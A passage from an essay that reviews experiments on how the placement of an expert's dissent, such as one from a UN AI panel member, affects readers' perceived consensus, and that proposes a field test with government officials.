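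Critics of the UN panel's report said it stressed catastrophic risk at the expense of present harms. In experiments by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, which Huber describes for the University of Zurich, reading about existential risk from AI didn't make people less worried about the harms AI already causes. A report that emphasizes the majority's concerns may therefore leave out other concerns without making readers worry less about them. But the experiments varied which risks people read about, not whether experts agreed, so they can't show how a signed dissent from a UN panel member would have affected readers.

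None of these experiments moved a dissent from one part of a report to another. Koehler's came closest. Some participants saw the table of votes before the two comments and others saw it after them, which made no difference to how much agreement they perceived. The order of the comments affected answers to only one question. Participants were more willing to base policy on the panel's opinion when they read the agreeing economist's comment first (3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87). However, they saw everything on one screen, whereas an annex may be 80 pages away.

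Koehler's other experiments suggest how much this might matter. Participants estimated the overall rating of unnamed films from a count of good, mixed and bad reviews, and some also read an extract from the best review and one from the worst. The extracts made them worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by about 0.3 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment. In a third version, they had to rate each extract before going on, so they couldn't skip it, and the effect was nearly 0.6. The versions differed in other small ways, but the most likely explanation for the larger effect is that participants paid more attention to the extracts.

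All of the experiments put the disagreement where people would see it. If attention matters this much, an annex is both safer and less useful than the experiments imply. A chair who moves Ruiz's objection to the back protects the finding from the doubt that Aklin and Urpelainen measured, but readers who never reach the annex don't learn her reasons.

A proper test would give officials different versions of the same AI report, with the same objection placed in the summary, in a footnote to the disputed sentence, in an annex, or nowhere. The experimenters would record who opened the page with the objection, and a week later ask the officials what the objection was and how confident they were in the finding. One version should include the majority's reply, since no reader in the studies above saw a dissent with a reply. If officials who received the annex gave the same answers as those whose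 report had no dissent, the parking hypothesis would be right about readers, even if the annex had improved the report's text before publication.
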